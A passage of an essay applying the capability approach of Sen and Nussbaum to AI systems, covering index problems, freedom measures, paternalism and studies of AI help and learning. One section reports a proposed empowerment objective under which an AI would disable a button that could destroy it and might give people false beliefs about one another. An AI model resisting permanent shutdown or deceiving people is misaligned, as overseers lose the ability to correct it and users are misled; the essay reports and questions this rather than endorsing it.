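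This is a strong argument for having some list, but it does not show that a philosopher should write it. Nussbaum would not leave the list to each country, because a country may be wrong. If a country decides that girls need no schooling, that does not make it just to deny them schooling, and women who have grown up as second-class citizens may have learned not to ask for more. Sen shares that concern about adapted preferences, so his faith in public discussion is a little surprising. But Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision and leaves its details and enforcement to each country, so in practice she and Sen may be closer than they sound.

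An AI company cannot easily use either method. Sen's requires a public that can deliberate, which the users of a global assistant are not. Nussbaum's provides a ready list, but she wrote it for constitutions, which citizens can interpret through their own courts and legislatures.

### The celibate and the misanthrope

Nussbaum says her list is political, a "module" (Rawls's term) that people can attach to very different religious and philosophical views. It guarantees capabilities without requiring anyone to use them. The Amish, for example, think it wrong to take part in politics but can support other people's right to vote. The items are also abstract enough that countries can apply them differently, so Germany can restrict speech more than the United States does.

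Nelson (2008), in *From Primary Goods to Capabilities*, argues that Nussbaum's list is still not neutral. Capability theorists had claimed that the items on it are like primary goods, which it is rational to want whatever else one wants. Nelson describes people who do not want them, including a celibate who thinks sexual satisfaction sinful, a misanthrope who sees no value in company, and someone who agrees with Hobbes that laughter expresses vanity. These people could not join the consensus Nussbaum hopes for, and they would have to help pay for things they reject, as the celibate would if his taxes bought another man's Viagra.

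The same thing can happen under Rawls's scheme if the other man buys the Viagra with his income support. But then the state has said only that he needs money, whereas a state that followed Nussbaum would be saying that opportunities for sexual satisfaction are part of a dignified life. In Patten's terms, the two policies might have the same effects but different justifications. Nelson, however, thinks capability theorists inherited the problem from Rawls, and that it also casts doubt on Rawls's account of primary goods.

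Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, replies that people can recognise that something matters in other lives without wanting it in their own. Hobbes, for example, could agree that other people need to laugh. The reply works less well for the celibate if he thinks sexual satisfaction is bad for everyone. Begon accepts that people who think a capability has no place in a reasonable life would threaten the consensus.

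Her own objection concerns people who lack a capability and do not miss it. An asexual woman has no sexual desire, so she cannot have the opportunity for sexual satisfaction as Nussbaum describes it. Nussbaum's capability for affiliation includes being able to imagine another person's situation, which some autistic people find hard. Many people in both groups think their lives are going well. If the state offers them a cure because it thinks a dignified life requires these functionings, it insults them even if they are free to refuse.

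Begon would therefore guarantee people control over certain areas of life instead of the opportunity to function in a particular way. The asexual woman may care a lot about being able to refuse a sexual relationship, so she has reason to support a guarantee of control over her sex life, and so does the celibate person. Someone still has to decide which areas are important enough, but people can probably agree on that more easily than on what people should do in those areas.

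Some defenders of capabilities accept some loss of neutrality. In *Beyond Equality of What*, Lowry argues that no liberal theory can answer Sen's criticism of Rawls and remain neutral in the conventional sense. In *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, Lowry (2011) defends a form of perfectionism, the view that a state may promote things because they make lives better, and argues that at least one familiar kind of neutrality is compatible with it and even requires it.

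How much neutrality a list loses depends on which capabilities it includes. Hardly anyone rejects food or the ability to move about, so a list limited to these would be almost as neutral as Rawls's. A developer would need a much better argument for including play or a concern for plants.

### When an AI benefits someone

London and Heidari use a list like Nussbaum's to set a minimum and otherwise judge an AI system by the person's own values. The minimum, *θ*, is a threshold for each basic capability, and it can be lower for someone whose disability puts the usual level out of reach. *Q\** is the part of the person's capability set that keeps her at or above every threshold. Her considered values, *v*, give each combination of functionings a score for each of her aims. *M* contains her best available lives, which are the combinations where she couldn't do better on one aim without doing worse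 on another.

If Ruth's only aims are reading and seeing her sister, her best lives before the app are the three combinations that cost her £40, because each is better than the others in one way and worse in another. With the app, 20 hours of reading and one visit is better than the first two combinations, but not better than two visits and no reading.

London and Heidari give two conditions that an AI's effect on a person must meet to be morally permissible. *Q′* is the person's capability set after the AI has affected her.

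1. *Q\** must not become empty. The person must still have some way of living above every threshold.
2. For every *b* in *M*, there must be some *b′* in *Q′* that is at least as good on every one of her aims.

Meeting these conditions does not make a system beneficial. A voice-controlled speaker that saves its owner from reaching for his phone gives him a new option, but London and Heidari call this a weak benefit if it makes no difference to his basic capabilities or his plans. They reserve the word "assistance" for meaningful benefits, and either of two further conditions is sufficient:

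1. The system improves *Q\**. Every combination in it has a replacement that gives at least as much access to the basic capabilities, and at least one has a replacement that gives more. A system that finds people under collapsed buildings might do this.
2. The system improves *M*. Every combination in it has a replacement at least as good on all the person's aims, and at least one has a better replacement. A model that builds web pages for a shopkeeper who could never afford a programmer might do this.

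Ruth's app meets the last condition, because two of her best lives have a better replacement and she can still choose the third. Now suppose the council gives her the app free but cuts a taxi subsidy to pay for it, so that each visit costs £40. She can read for 20 hours and visit once, but she can't afford two visits. However much reading she gains, the council has broken the second necessary condition, unless Ruth herself ranks reading and visits on a single scale and prefers the new arrangement.

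That strictness protects people from helpers who trade away something they care about, but it also makes the condition hard to apply when people compete. Whichever of two equally qualified applicants an AI model recommends for the only vacancy, it may put the other's best life out of reach. London and Heidari say that their model does not determine whose interests should come first, so it suits an assistant with one user much better than a system that divides a city's mobility fund.

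The model applies fairly clearly to the man who wants to work half-time and write the history of his town. He may choose to live below a threshold, in a cold flat on cheap food, as long as he is free to do otherwise. An assistant advances his plan by drawing up his budget. But if it also sends his resignation from the full-time job, and he can never get the job back, it might leave him with no way to live above the thresholds. The first necessary condition would then forbid the help he asked for.

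### Paternalism, coercion and the rest

London and Heidari allow a little paternalism. In an example they adapt from Alan Goldman, a man is so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train when he wants to go uptown, and his friend drags him off. They think the friend is justified if she knows what he would choose, he doesn't know a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the means are proportionate, which rules out stopping the whole train.

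Their AI examples are mostly restrictions that people impose on themselves, such as software that blocks messages its owner might send when drunk. The gambler who asks an assistant to block betting sites is in the same position, because his considered values favour the block.

Suppose instead that Ruth's daughter sets up the reading app to report Ruth's movements. She wants Ruth to be safe, but Ruth has thought about it and cares more about privacy. London and Heidari call this unjustified paternalism. If the daughter threatens to stop doing the shopping unless Ruth accepts, she also coerces Ruth, because coercion works by force or by a threat that someone has no right to make. If she hides the setting, she deceives Ruth by controlling what Ruth knows about her options.

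Exploitation has a different motive. The company might design the app to keep Ruth buying audiobooks she does not want, for its own profit. Domination is the broadest of these wrongs and includes both unjustified paternalism and exploitation. It occurs when someone has enough power over Ruth's information or circumstances to get her to do what he wants, whatever her own values are. A political campaign that chose which news stories the app read to her could dominate her without making money from it.

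Most of these wrongs violate the second necessary condition, and the worst also violate the first. Exploitation is harder to count as a violation, because an unfair offer can add to a person's options, and she may accept it with full knowledge of the terms. London and Heidari say it still violates the first condition, since Nussbaum's capability for affiliation includes being treated as an equal. That may be right, but applying the condition then requires already knowing which offers are unfair.

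The model also treats a person's values as fixed. An assistant that talked the historian out of wanting to write his book, without lying to him, might leave his goods, characteristics and social conditions unchanged, and so violate neither of the model's conditions. This is a serious omission for a system that mainly converses with people. The model still relies on a theory of well-being, too. Above the thresholds, it defines a person's good as the life she would choose on reflection, which is close to a desire theory.

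### Auditing a meal service

London and Heidari offer their conditions as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and do not want developers to turn them into code. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) propose something more practical, an internal audit for medical AI focused on conversion factors. Auditors would ask which of these factors patients need to benefit from a system, and how its design accounts for them.

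Ratti and Graves's real example is an algorithm that American health services used to predict which patients were at risk. It treated past spending on a patient's care as a sign of how ill the patient was. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Ratti and Graves say this happened because spending reflects illness only among people who can get care, which in the United States may depend on insurance, a steady job and living near a clinic.

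They also imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses an AI tool to choose recipients based on their medical records. The developers may assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave. They may leave out scanned paper records because they are full of errors, and so miss patients from poor districts. A missing blood test could mean that a patient had no transport to the clinic, ignored the doctor's advice, or tested herself carefully at home and never reported the results. The tool will choose badly if it treats all three patients alike.

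The audit has four steps. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool, and software flags the passages relevant to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists study those passages, then meet the developers to discuss changes to the design. Ratti and Graves propose this audit but do not report a trial of it, so it is unclear how often the meetings would change anything.

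For simplicity, they audit the meal service only for its effect on health, although Nussbaum would not let a gain in health make up for a shortfall below the threshold in another capability. A patient who used to eat at a lunch club might stay at home once the meals start arriving. Her blood sugar could improve while she lost most of her social contact, and this would count as a success in an audit of health alone.

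## Measuring bundles of goods and sets of options

The patient who stops going to her lunch club has better blood sugar and less company. Whether the meal service has increased or reduced her capability depends on how much each change counts. Comparing two incomes takes only arithmetic, but comparing two mixtures of income and authority, or two sets of opportunities, seems to require weights. People who disagree about how to live will probably disagree about the weights too.

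### The index problem

Robert Paul Wolff (2022) explains in *The Indexing Problem* that the parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance can easily choose between two societies if one promises at least as much of every primary good as the other and more of one. If it promises more opportunity but less wealth, they can't choose without an index that combines the two goods.

Rawls thought that weighing primary goods against each other was a smaller problem than it looked, because equal liberties need no weighing and better-off people often have more of both authority and income. He needed a precise index only for the least advantaged, and would set its weights by asking which combination of goods a representative member of that group would rationally prefer. He admitted that this relied on intuition.

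The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1973 that weighing several primary goods against one another is in principle as hard as comparing different people's well-being, the problem that the goods were supposed to avoid. Charles Plott published an impossibility result about Rawls's theory in 1978. Later work in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many rankings into one, found that only very simple and unattractive indexes of primary goods fit Rawls's argument. These indexes give one good so much more weight than another that, for example, a slightly grander post would outweigh any difference in pay.

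In *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, Fleurbaey (2006) discusses a dilemma that Richard Arneson raised about how to weight the items in an index. If the weights are the same for everyone, people with unusual preferences can complain that the index measures how well off they are by someone else's conception of the good. If the weights follow each person's own preferences, the index starts to look like a measure of welfare.

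### More of everything

The principle that one person is better off than another if she has more of every good doesn't require weights. But Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, prove that even this principle conflicts with respect for people's preferences.

Suppose a socialist and a shopkeeper work in the same firm, which has two plans for sharing out pay and days in charge. The socialist would give up £4,000 a year to be in charge for one more day a month, and the shopkeeper would give up £1,000.

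| | Socialist | Shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | £42,000 and 3 days | £22,000 and 11 days |
| Plan Y | £20,000 and 10 days | £40,000 and 2 days |

Both prefer Plan Y. If we convert days into money at each person's own rate, the socialist's bundle is worth £54,000 to her under X and £60,000 under Y, and the shopkeeper's is worth £33,000 to him under X and £42,000 under Y. But each bundle in Plan X contains more pay and more days than one of the bundles in Plan Y, so anyone who looks only at the bundles will choose X. If we try to respect both ideas at once, we go round in a circle:

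1. The socialist is better off under Y than under X, because she prefers it.
2. The socialist under X is better off than the shopkeeper under Y, because she has more of both goods.
3. The shopkeeper is better off under Y than under X, because he prefers it.
4. The shopkeeper under X is better off than the socialist under Y, because he has more of both goods.

It follows that the socialist under Y is better off than she is under Y, which is absurd. Fleurbaey and Trannoy show that such conflicts arise whenever two people's preferences differ, however slightly. Fleurbaey proves a similar result for sets of options.

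He sides with preferences, which seems right here, since the shopkeeper has little use for most of his days in charge. Fleurbaey and Trannoy would still compare bundles directly where reliable information about preferences is unavailable or would be wrong to use. Their example is the black market in kidneys, which reveals how little money some poor people will accept for a kidney.

Fleurbaey also describes a way out of Arneson's dilemma. We choose a reference bundle and find what multiple of it each person would consider exactly as good as what she has. This uses people's own preferences but does not measure how happy they are. If the reference bundle is £4,000 and 2 days, then under Plan Y the socialist has the equivalent of 5 bundles and the shopkeeper 7, so the shopkeeper counts as better off. If the reference bundle is £20,000 and 1 day, the socialist has the equivalent of 2.5 bundles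 and the shopkeeper 2, so the socialist counts as better off.

The method therefore works, but whoever picks the reference bundle can decide who counts as worse off. Fleurbaey mentions an equal share of everything available as one possible reference. That is easier to defend than an arbitrary bundle, but defending it still requires an argument about fairness. Rawls might not have objected, because he said constructing the index was a moral and practical problem, not a scientific one.

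### Counting options

Capability theorists have to compare sets of options, which is harder still because a person will never take most of the options in a set. Economists have traditionally valued a set by its best option alone. By this measure, a graduate who wants to be an engineer loses nothing if her society closes every other profession to her.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a measure of the freedom that a set offers, apart from how good its best option is. They proposed three axioms:

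1. **No choice.** Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
2. **Some choice.** A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. **Independence.** If we add the same new option to two sets, or remove one that they share, their ranking does not change.

Each axiom looks reasonable, but together they imply that the only measure of freedom is the number of options. Foster (2010) gives a short proof in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, illustrated here with careers. By the first axiom, having to be a teacher and having to be an engineer offer equal freedom. If we add nursing to both, then by the third axiom {teaching, nursing} and {engineering, nursing} also offer equal freedom. Swapping one career at a time shows that all pairs do.

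By the second axiom, {teaching, nursing} offers more freedom than {nursing}. If law is added to both sets, {teaching, nursing, law} still offers more than {nursing, law}. So three careers offer more freedom than two, and by the same step four offer more than three, whatever the careers are.

It is hard to accept that the number of options measures freedom, because a graduate offered the same filing job at fifty identical desks would then have more freedom than someone choosing among medicine, law and engineering. Some critics have proposed measuring how different the options are instead, but then someone has to decide which differences matter.

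Foster traces the trouble to the first axiom. He shows that if we keep it and weaken the other two, we still get a counting rule, except that extra options may stop adding freedom after a certain number. The axiom has some appeal, because a person with one option has no choice, however good the option is. Foster thinks counting makes sense if we know nothing about the options except that they are different, but we usually know much more.

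### Rankings with gaps

Sen had rejected this kind of neutrality before Pattanaik and Xu published their theorem. In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) says that combining capabilities into one measure requires weights, and that choosing them is "inescapably evaluational". He says the same about valuing whole sets of options. On his view, we cannot measure how much freedom people have before asking what their options are worth.

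Sen thinks we can make comparisons without a complete set of weights. If several sets are reasonable, we can accept the comparisons on which they all agree and leave the others open. He calls this the intersection approach and thinks it can settle many cases.

Foster works out a version for sets of options. Jill has just graduated and doesn't yet know what she will want. One town offers her teaching and civil engineering, while another offers teaching, typing and filing. Under Foster's rule, the first town offers her at least as much freedom if, under every preference she might have, her best option there is at least as good as her best option in the second. If she might come to prefer either teaching or engineering, but would never put typing or filing above both, the first town offers more freedom even though it has fewer jobs. If she might also come to like filing best, the rule does not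 rank the towns.

The size of the gaps depends on which preferences we treat as possible. If there is only one, the rule compares the best job in each town and has no gaps. If Jill might have any preference, it ranks one town above another only when the first has every job the second has and at least one more. Someone still has to judge which preferences to take seriously, but this is less demanding than choosing exact weights.

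Partial rankings suit an assistant with one user fairly well. The assistant never has to compare her with anyone else, so it avoids the circle that the socialist and the shopkeeper created. It can recommend changes that are better on every preference she might have, and ask her about the rest. But Pogge's complaint that a tax office can't work with a partial ranking still applies to a system that has to divide a fund.

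One could fill the gaps by giving each possible preference a probability and averaging over them, as Arrow suggested in 1995. But Foster notes that if all preferences are possible and equally likely, the result can be the same as counting the options.

### A measure of power for an AI

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure without gaps as an AI system's objective. Sen's capabilities inspired the measure, but the AI neither knows nor tries to learn what people actually want. The measure starts with a large set of goals a person might have, where a goal is any condition the world could meet, such as Ruth being at her sister's house.

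For each goal *g*, the AI estimates *C_g*, the probability that the person would reach it if she tried, reduced somewhat for delay. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for what she expects other people to do. Her power, *I*, is then

*I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ*

where Σ means adding up over all the goals. The number ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so reliable goals count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it at 2. Without any reduction for delay, this gives:

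| Goals within reach | Sum of *C²* | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One, for certain | 1 | 0 bits |
| Two, each for certain | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Four, each with probability ½ | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits |

A person with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has no more power on this measure than someone who can reach only one goal, with certainty, and so has no choice. Because the measure uses a logarithm, the power from independent choices adds up. If Ruth can choose between two books and, independently, between two routes to her sister's house, she has four combinations and 2 bits of power, one from each choice.

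Heitzig and Potham add a distributive rule to the metric that gives most weight to the people with least power. On one setting, if four people have 1 bit of power each, no gain to three of them can make up for the fourth losing theirs. The AI also takes account of people's future power. It chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but does not always choose the highest-scoring one, in case the metric has missed something important.

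Heitzig and Potham prove what such an AI would tend to do in some very simple situations. It would not offer a person endless options, because people choose less accurately from long menus. For someone who makes occasional mistakes, the best number of options might be about 19. If a person gives the wrong command one time in ten and waiting does her little harm, the AI would ask her to confirm once before acting. It would usually let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because losing its help for good would leave them with less power.

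The last result will worry anyone who wants to be able to shut an AI down permanently. Heitzig and Potham also expect, but do not prove, that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another when this would help those people reach their goals. The paper contains no experiments, but Heitzig and Potham leave testing to a companion paper and call for independent researchers to look for faults in the whole approach.

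### Whether the measure escapes the objection to counting

One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, neutrality, makes a person's power depend only on how attainable her possible goals are, not on what those goals are. This is very close to Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom. If every goal is either certain or impossible, Heitzig and Potham's formula ranks people's situations by the number of goals they can reach. Foster had conjectured that extending the counting axioms to options that people have only to some degree would produce a sum of this form.

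The formula improves on simple counting, because remote possibilities add very little and confusing menus can reduce a person's power. But it still gives trivial differences between goals full weight. This matters a lot in the case of Ruth, who has £40 a week and can't read print. Suppose we count every combination of whole hours of reading and visits to her sister as a separate goal, and she can reach any that she can afford.

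| Ruth's situation | Combinations she can afford | Power |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| App at £5, visits at £20 | 43 | 5.4 bits |
| Free app, visits at £40 | 42 | 5.4 bits |

In the last situation, the council replaces Ruth's taxi subsidy with the app, and she loses her second weekly visit. This violates London and Heidari's conditions unless she prefers the trade. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, the trade more than doubles her power, because reading for eleven hours and reading for twelve count as different goals, and each counts as much as a second visit. If we divided her reading only into "a little" and "a lot", the gain would be much smaller.

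Heitzig and Potham object to London and Heidari's model partly because a list of basic capabilities is hard to compile. Their own model needs a list of possible goals instead, and deciding how finely to divide that list requires the value judgements that they kept out of the formula. They recognise some of this danger, and warn that the choice of goals and level of detail could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models.

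They also mention a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and weights them accordingly. Ruth's second visit could then count for more than her twelfth hour of reading. But the AI would no longer be neutral and, like an AI that aims at well-being, it could raise its score by persuading her to want whatever is easiest to get.

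## Promoting capabilities or promoting achieved functionings

An AI that followed Heitzig and Potham would count the goals Ruth could reach, whether or not she reached them. Many capability theorists similarly want governments to give adults opportunities and let them decide which to take. The alternative is to promote the functionings themselves, so that people actually eat well and are healthy.

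In his 1985 lectures, published as *The Standard of Living*, Sen compares two people who are starving. One is too poor to buy food, and the other has chosen not to eat for religious reasons. They may be equally undernourished, but only the second is fasting, because fasting means not eating when one could.

Suppose someone can choose between four ways of life and picks the first. If the other three then become unavailable, they still have the life they chose, but Sen thinks it reasonable to say that their standard of living has fallen a little. Even so, Sen thinks judgements about living standards should focus mostly on achieved functionings, because these are what a person's life consists of.

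### Reasons to stop at capability

A government whose goal was a well-nourished population would have a reason to make a man break his religious fast. If its goal was the capability to be well nourished, it would have no such reason, because he can already eat whenever he likes. Nussbaum gives similar examples from her own list of capabilities, such as someone who has plenty of opportunities for play but prefers to work all the time. The state should not force him to take time off.

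Promoting capabilities also accommodates people who disagree about how to live. The Amish, for example, can accept a right to vote but not a duty to do so.

People also have aims other than their own well-being. Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from how far he achieves his aims, and notes that someone who makes great personal sacrifices to win a political struggle may achieve his aims very well while his well-being is low. The man writing the history of his home town may be in a similar position. An assistant that tried to maximise his health and social life would count his plan as a failure even if he finished the book and never regretted it.

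Respecting people's choices does not always mean giving them what they want in the moment. A smoker can crave a cigarette while judging that his life would be better without it. Sen argues that the question of paternalism arises when a helper rejects a person's own evaluation of his life, which may differ from what he enjoys, desires or chooses. An assistant that reminds the smoker of his decision to quit is therefore not being paternalistic, even if the reminder irritates him.

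### Children, health and dignity

Nussbaum thinks functionings matter as well as capabilities. She says capabilities would be pointless if people never used them and slept through their lives. She makes capability the usual political goal for adults, but allows several exceptions.

The case for promoting achieved functionings is clearest with children. A seven-year-old who would rather not learn to read can't yet judge what she would be giving up, and if she doesn't learn, she will have far fewer options at twenty. Nussbaum therefore supports compulsory schooling, which promotes a functioning now for the sake of capabilities later.

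Health and safety are a partial exception. Most states regulate buildings, food and medicines rather than leaving these matters entirely to individual choice. Nussbaum thinks such rules can be justified because health supports so many other capabilities, and because investigating every medicine would be a great burden for each citizen. The second reason supports banning a contaminated drug more clearly than banning cake, since people already know roughly how cake affects their health.

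Her third exception is dignity. She imagines a state that gives each citizen a penny and offers to treat him with respect if he hands it back, or to humiliate him if he keeps it. The citizen has the capability to be treated with respect, at a trivial price, but a decent state would treat him with respect without making such an offer.

Researchers also have a practical reason to look at functionings, because they can observe what people achieve much more easily than what people could have achieved. Sen reports that in rural India girls showed more signs of undernourishment than boys in the same village, and sometimes in the same family. We can safely assume the girls weren't choosing to fast, so their undernourishment indicates that they lacked the opportunity to be well nourished. Inferences from achievement to opportunity are less certain for adults. If fewer women than men in a town have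 paid jobs, the women may lack opportunities or may prefer to be at home, and a survey of employment won't show which.

### Choices that reduce later choice

A man who takes a drug that will destroy his memory exercises a capability today and permanently loses many others. Anyone who wants him to have capabilities throughout his life has a reason to stop him.

In "Capability Paternalism" (2014), Rutger Claassen argues that such reasons are hard to limit. Starting from Nussbaum's exceptions, he identifies five kinds of case in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings. He warns that some could expand until paternalism was no longer exceptional.

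Almost any functioning helps to maintain the matching capability, so a helper who wanted to protect all of a person's future options could end up supervising his whole week. People who never exercise become less able to walk, those who see nobody may lose the confidence to make friends, and those who stop using a language gradually lose it.

One way to limit this is to intervene only when a loss is severe, likely and hard to reverse. The memory-destroying drug meets all three conditions. The historian's cold flat does not, as long as he can still go back to full-time work. But the limit depends on how much capability people are supposed to keep. If the threshold for health is high enough, an ordinary lazy winter could put someone below it.

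### What food does for a baby

A baby benefits greatly from being fed, but it has not chosen to eat and could not have chosen otherwise. G. A. Cohen (1990), in "Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities", used this case to argue that Sen had conflated what goods enable people to do with what goods do for people.

On Cohen's account, goods can help people in three ways:

1. They give people capabilities, which people may or may not use.
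2. When people do use these capabilities, goods help them to do valuable things or reach desirable states.
3. Some goods benefit people directly, without anyone having to exercise a capability. Food does this for the baby, and an insecticide that kills malarial mosquitoes does it for a whole village.

Cohen used "midfare" for the effects goods have on a person that come between having the goods and getting welfare from them. Porridge is a good, being nourished by it is midfare, and enjoying it is welfare. A sick child may be nourished by porridge he hates. Capability is only part of midfare, so a theorist who counts only capability will miss some of what the porridge does for him.

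Sen later replied that freedom includes living as one would choose, even when somebody else brings it about. The villagers would choose not to have malaria, so the insecticide makes them freer. This is plausible for the villagers but much less plausible for a baby, who has no view about nutrition. And if every welcome benefit counts as freedom, calling people free no longer implies that they had any say in the matter. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, nonetheless defends the place of freedom in the capability approach.

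People also get many benefits from AI without any effort. If a bank's AI model blocks a fraudulent payment from Ruth's account while she is asleep, she is protected in much the same way as the villagers. She would gain nothing from having to exercise a capability first. Unlike the baby, though, she can find out about the system and object if it blocks the wrong payments.

### Counting the achievement and the freedom together

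Sen suggested that a functioning could be "refined" by describing it together with the alternatives a person had. Choosing to go hungry when there is food in the house would then be a different functioning from going hungry because there is none. In "Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings" (2006), Fleurbaey proposed using refined functionings as the metric, which would mean recording both what each person achieves and the options she had.

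Four people show what this adds:

| Person | What the person achieves | What the person could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eating dinner at home | Nourished | Nourished or hungry |
| Religious faster | Hungry | Nourished or hungry |
| Person too poor to eat | Hungry | Hungry only |
| Hunger striker fed by force | Nourished | Nourished only |

If we look only at achievements, we can't tell the fasting person from the poor person, or the diner from the hunger striker. If we look only at capabilities, we can't tell the diner from the fasting person. Fleurbaey's metric distinguishes all four people.

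The difference between someone who eats and someone who fasts matters because a person with good options may still end up badly off. Suppose a man with a full fridge has hardly eaten for a month. A capability theorist can say that if he is severely depressed, he does not really have the capability to eat well. That is reasonable, but his friends would discover the problem only by noticing his weight loss.

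Recording both things does not settle how to weigh them. The diner is clearly better off than the person who is too poor to eat, but comparing the person who is fasting with the hunger striker requires a judgement about how much health a given amount of freedom is worth. The proposal also requires twice as much information. An assistant with one user can often get it by asking him why he isn't eating, but a government statistician would find that harder.

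### When an AI does the task

When an AI does something for a person, the achievement can improve while the person's own ability stays the same or gets worse. *The education of an AI skeptic*, by the economist David Deming (2026), describes a course at Brown University where students averaged 96 per cent on a take-home exam that supposedly banned AI. The professor, who suspected cheating, held the final exam in person, and the average fell to 49 per cent. These were different exams and many students had dropped the course in between, so the gap doesn't measure how much AI contributed. But the example shows why we need to distinguish what people can produce with a tool from what they can do without it.

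Bastani, Bastani and colleagues measured both in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; journal version 2025). Their experiment involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

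The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only their books and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, a chat program similar to ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

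An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the average score for students without AI and the estimated effect of each program. Adding these together gives the following scores out of 100:

| Condition | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent but had no significant effect on exam scores. Anyone who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both programs were helping.

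GPT Base was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers. But they think exam scores were lower mainly because students used it as a "crutch". The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" Today's models are far better at school mathematics than GPT-4, so the same students would probably get higher practice scores now. If Bastani and colleagues are right about why exam scores were lower, however, a more accurate model would not by itself solve the problem.

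Students who had used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had. If an AI had relied on users' ratings to measure whether it was increasing their abilities, the measurement would have been wrong in both cases.

Adults learning a new skill at work had similar difficulties. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to write code with a software library that was new to them. The AI company Anthropic, which published an account of the study, reports that it had 52 participants, mostly junior engineers. In a design partly like the school trial's, one group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request, the other had none, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

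The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was too small to rule out chance. Anthropic also reports how people used the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
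| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and people who ask for explanations might have done well anyway. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Still, the comparison between the two main groups was randomised, and its result agrees with the finding stated in the title of *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

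Other experiments have had better results. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, reviews 52 papers with strong evidence about cause and effect, selected from a collection of 1,686. In the review, which Sarah Schwartz covered for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), AI seemed more likely to help students learn when they used it to understand material than when they used it to produce work, although neither use helped consistently.

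In one study they reviewed, Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, students on an online mathematics platform began to spend less time after ChatGPT's release on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs. They also did relatively worse in supervised tests on the problems that were easy to paste. By contrast, American college students who used ordinary chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI. Some gains lasted up to a week, but Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether they last much longer.

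Deming is more optimistic. Of the 75 studies he read, 49 had broadly positive results, 16 were mixed or found no effect, and 10 were negative. The proportion of positive results was almost the same in the 14 studies he could confirm had registered their plans in advance, which suggests that researchers were not simply hiding their failures. Some caution is sensible, because the journalist Jill Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports an audit that found serious flaws in published summaries of this research. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that AI help generally makes people less able. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the AI does the part of the work that the person needed to practise.

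An assistant may not be able to tell whether it is building a user's skills or only helping them produce more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that companies' records show what people produce with AI, not whether they are getting better at doing it on their own. Fan proposes linking the records of consenting users to separate tests, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. Without something like this, an AI meant to promote capabilities would mostly be measuring achievements.

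### If the tool stays available

An exam without AI tests something people may seldom have to do. A person with a reliable tool has the capability that the tool provides, and nobody would judge Ruth's reading app a failure because she can't read when it is switched off.

Some skills are also losing importance for people who work with AI. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers' answers suggested that even reading code was becoming less relevant to their work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that fluency with AI tools was a separate skill that seniority did not reliably predict. A programmer who scores badly on a quiz about one library may be getting better at a skill she will use more.

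How much unaided ability matters therefore depends partly on how often the tool will be unavailable. Suppose the historian needs to read parish registers in seventeenth-century handwriting. With an AI app he can make out 95 of every 100 entries. Without it he could read 60 if he had spent a winter learning the script, and 5 if he had not. If nine archives in ten allow phones, learning the script raises the average number he can read from 86 to 91.5, which may not be worth a winter's work. If only half of them do, it raises the average from 50 to 77.5.

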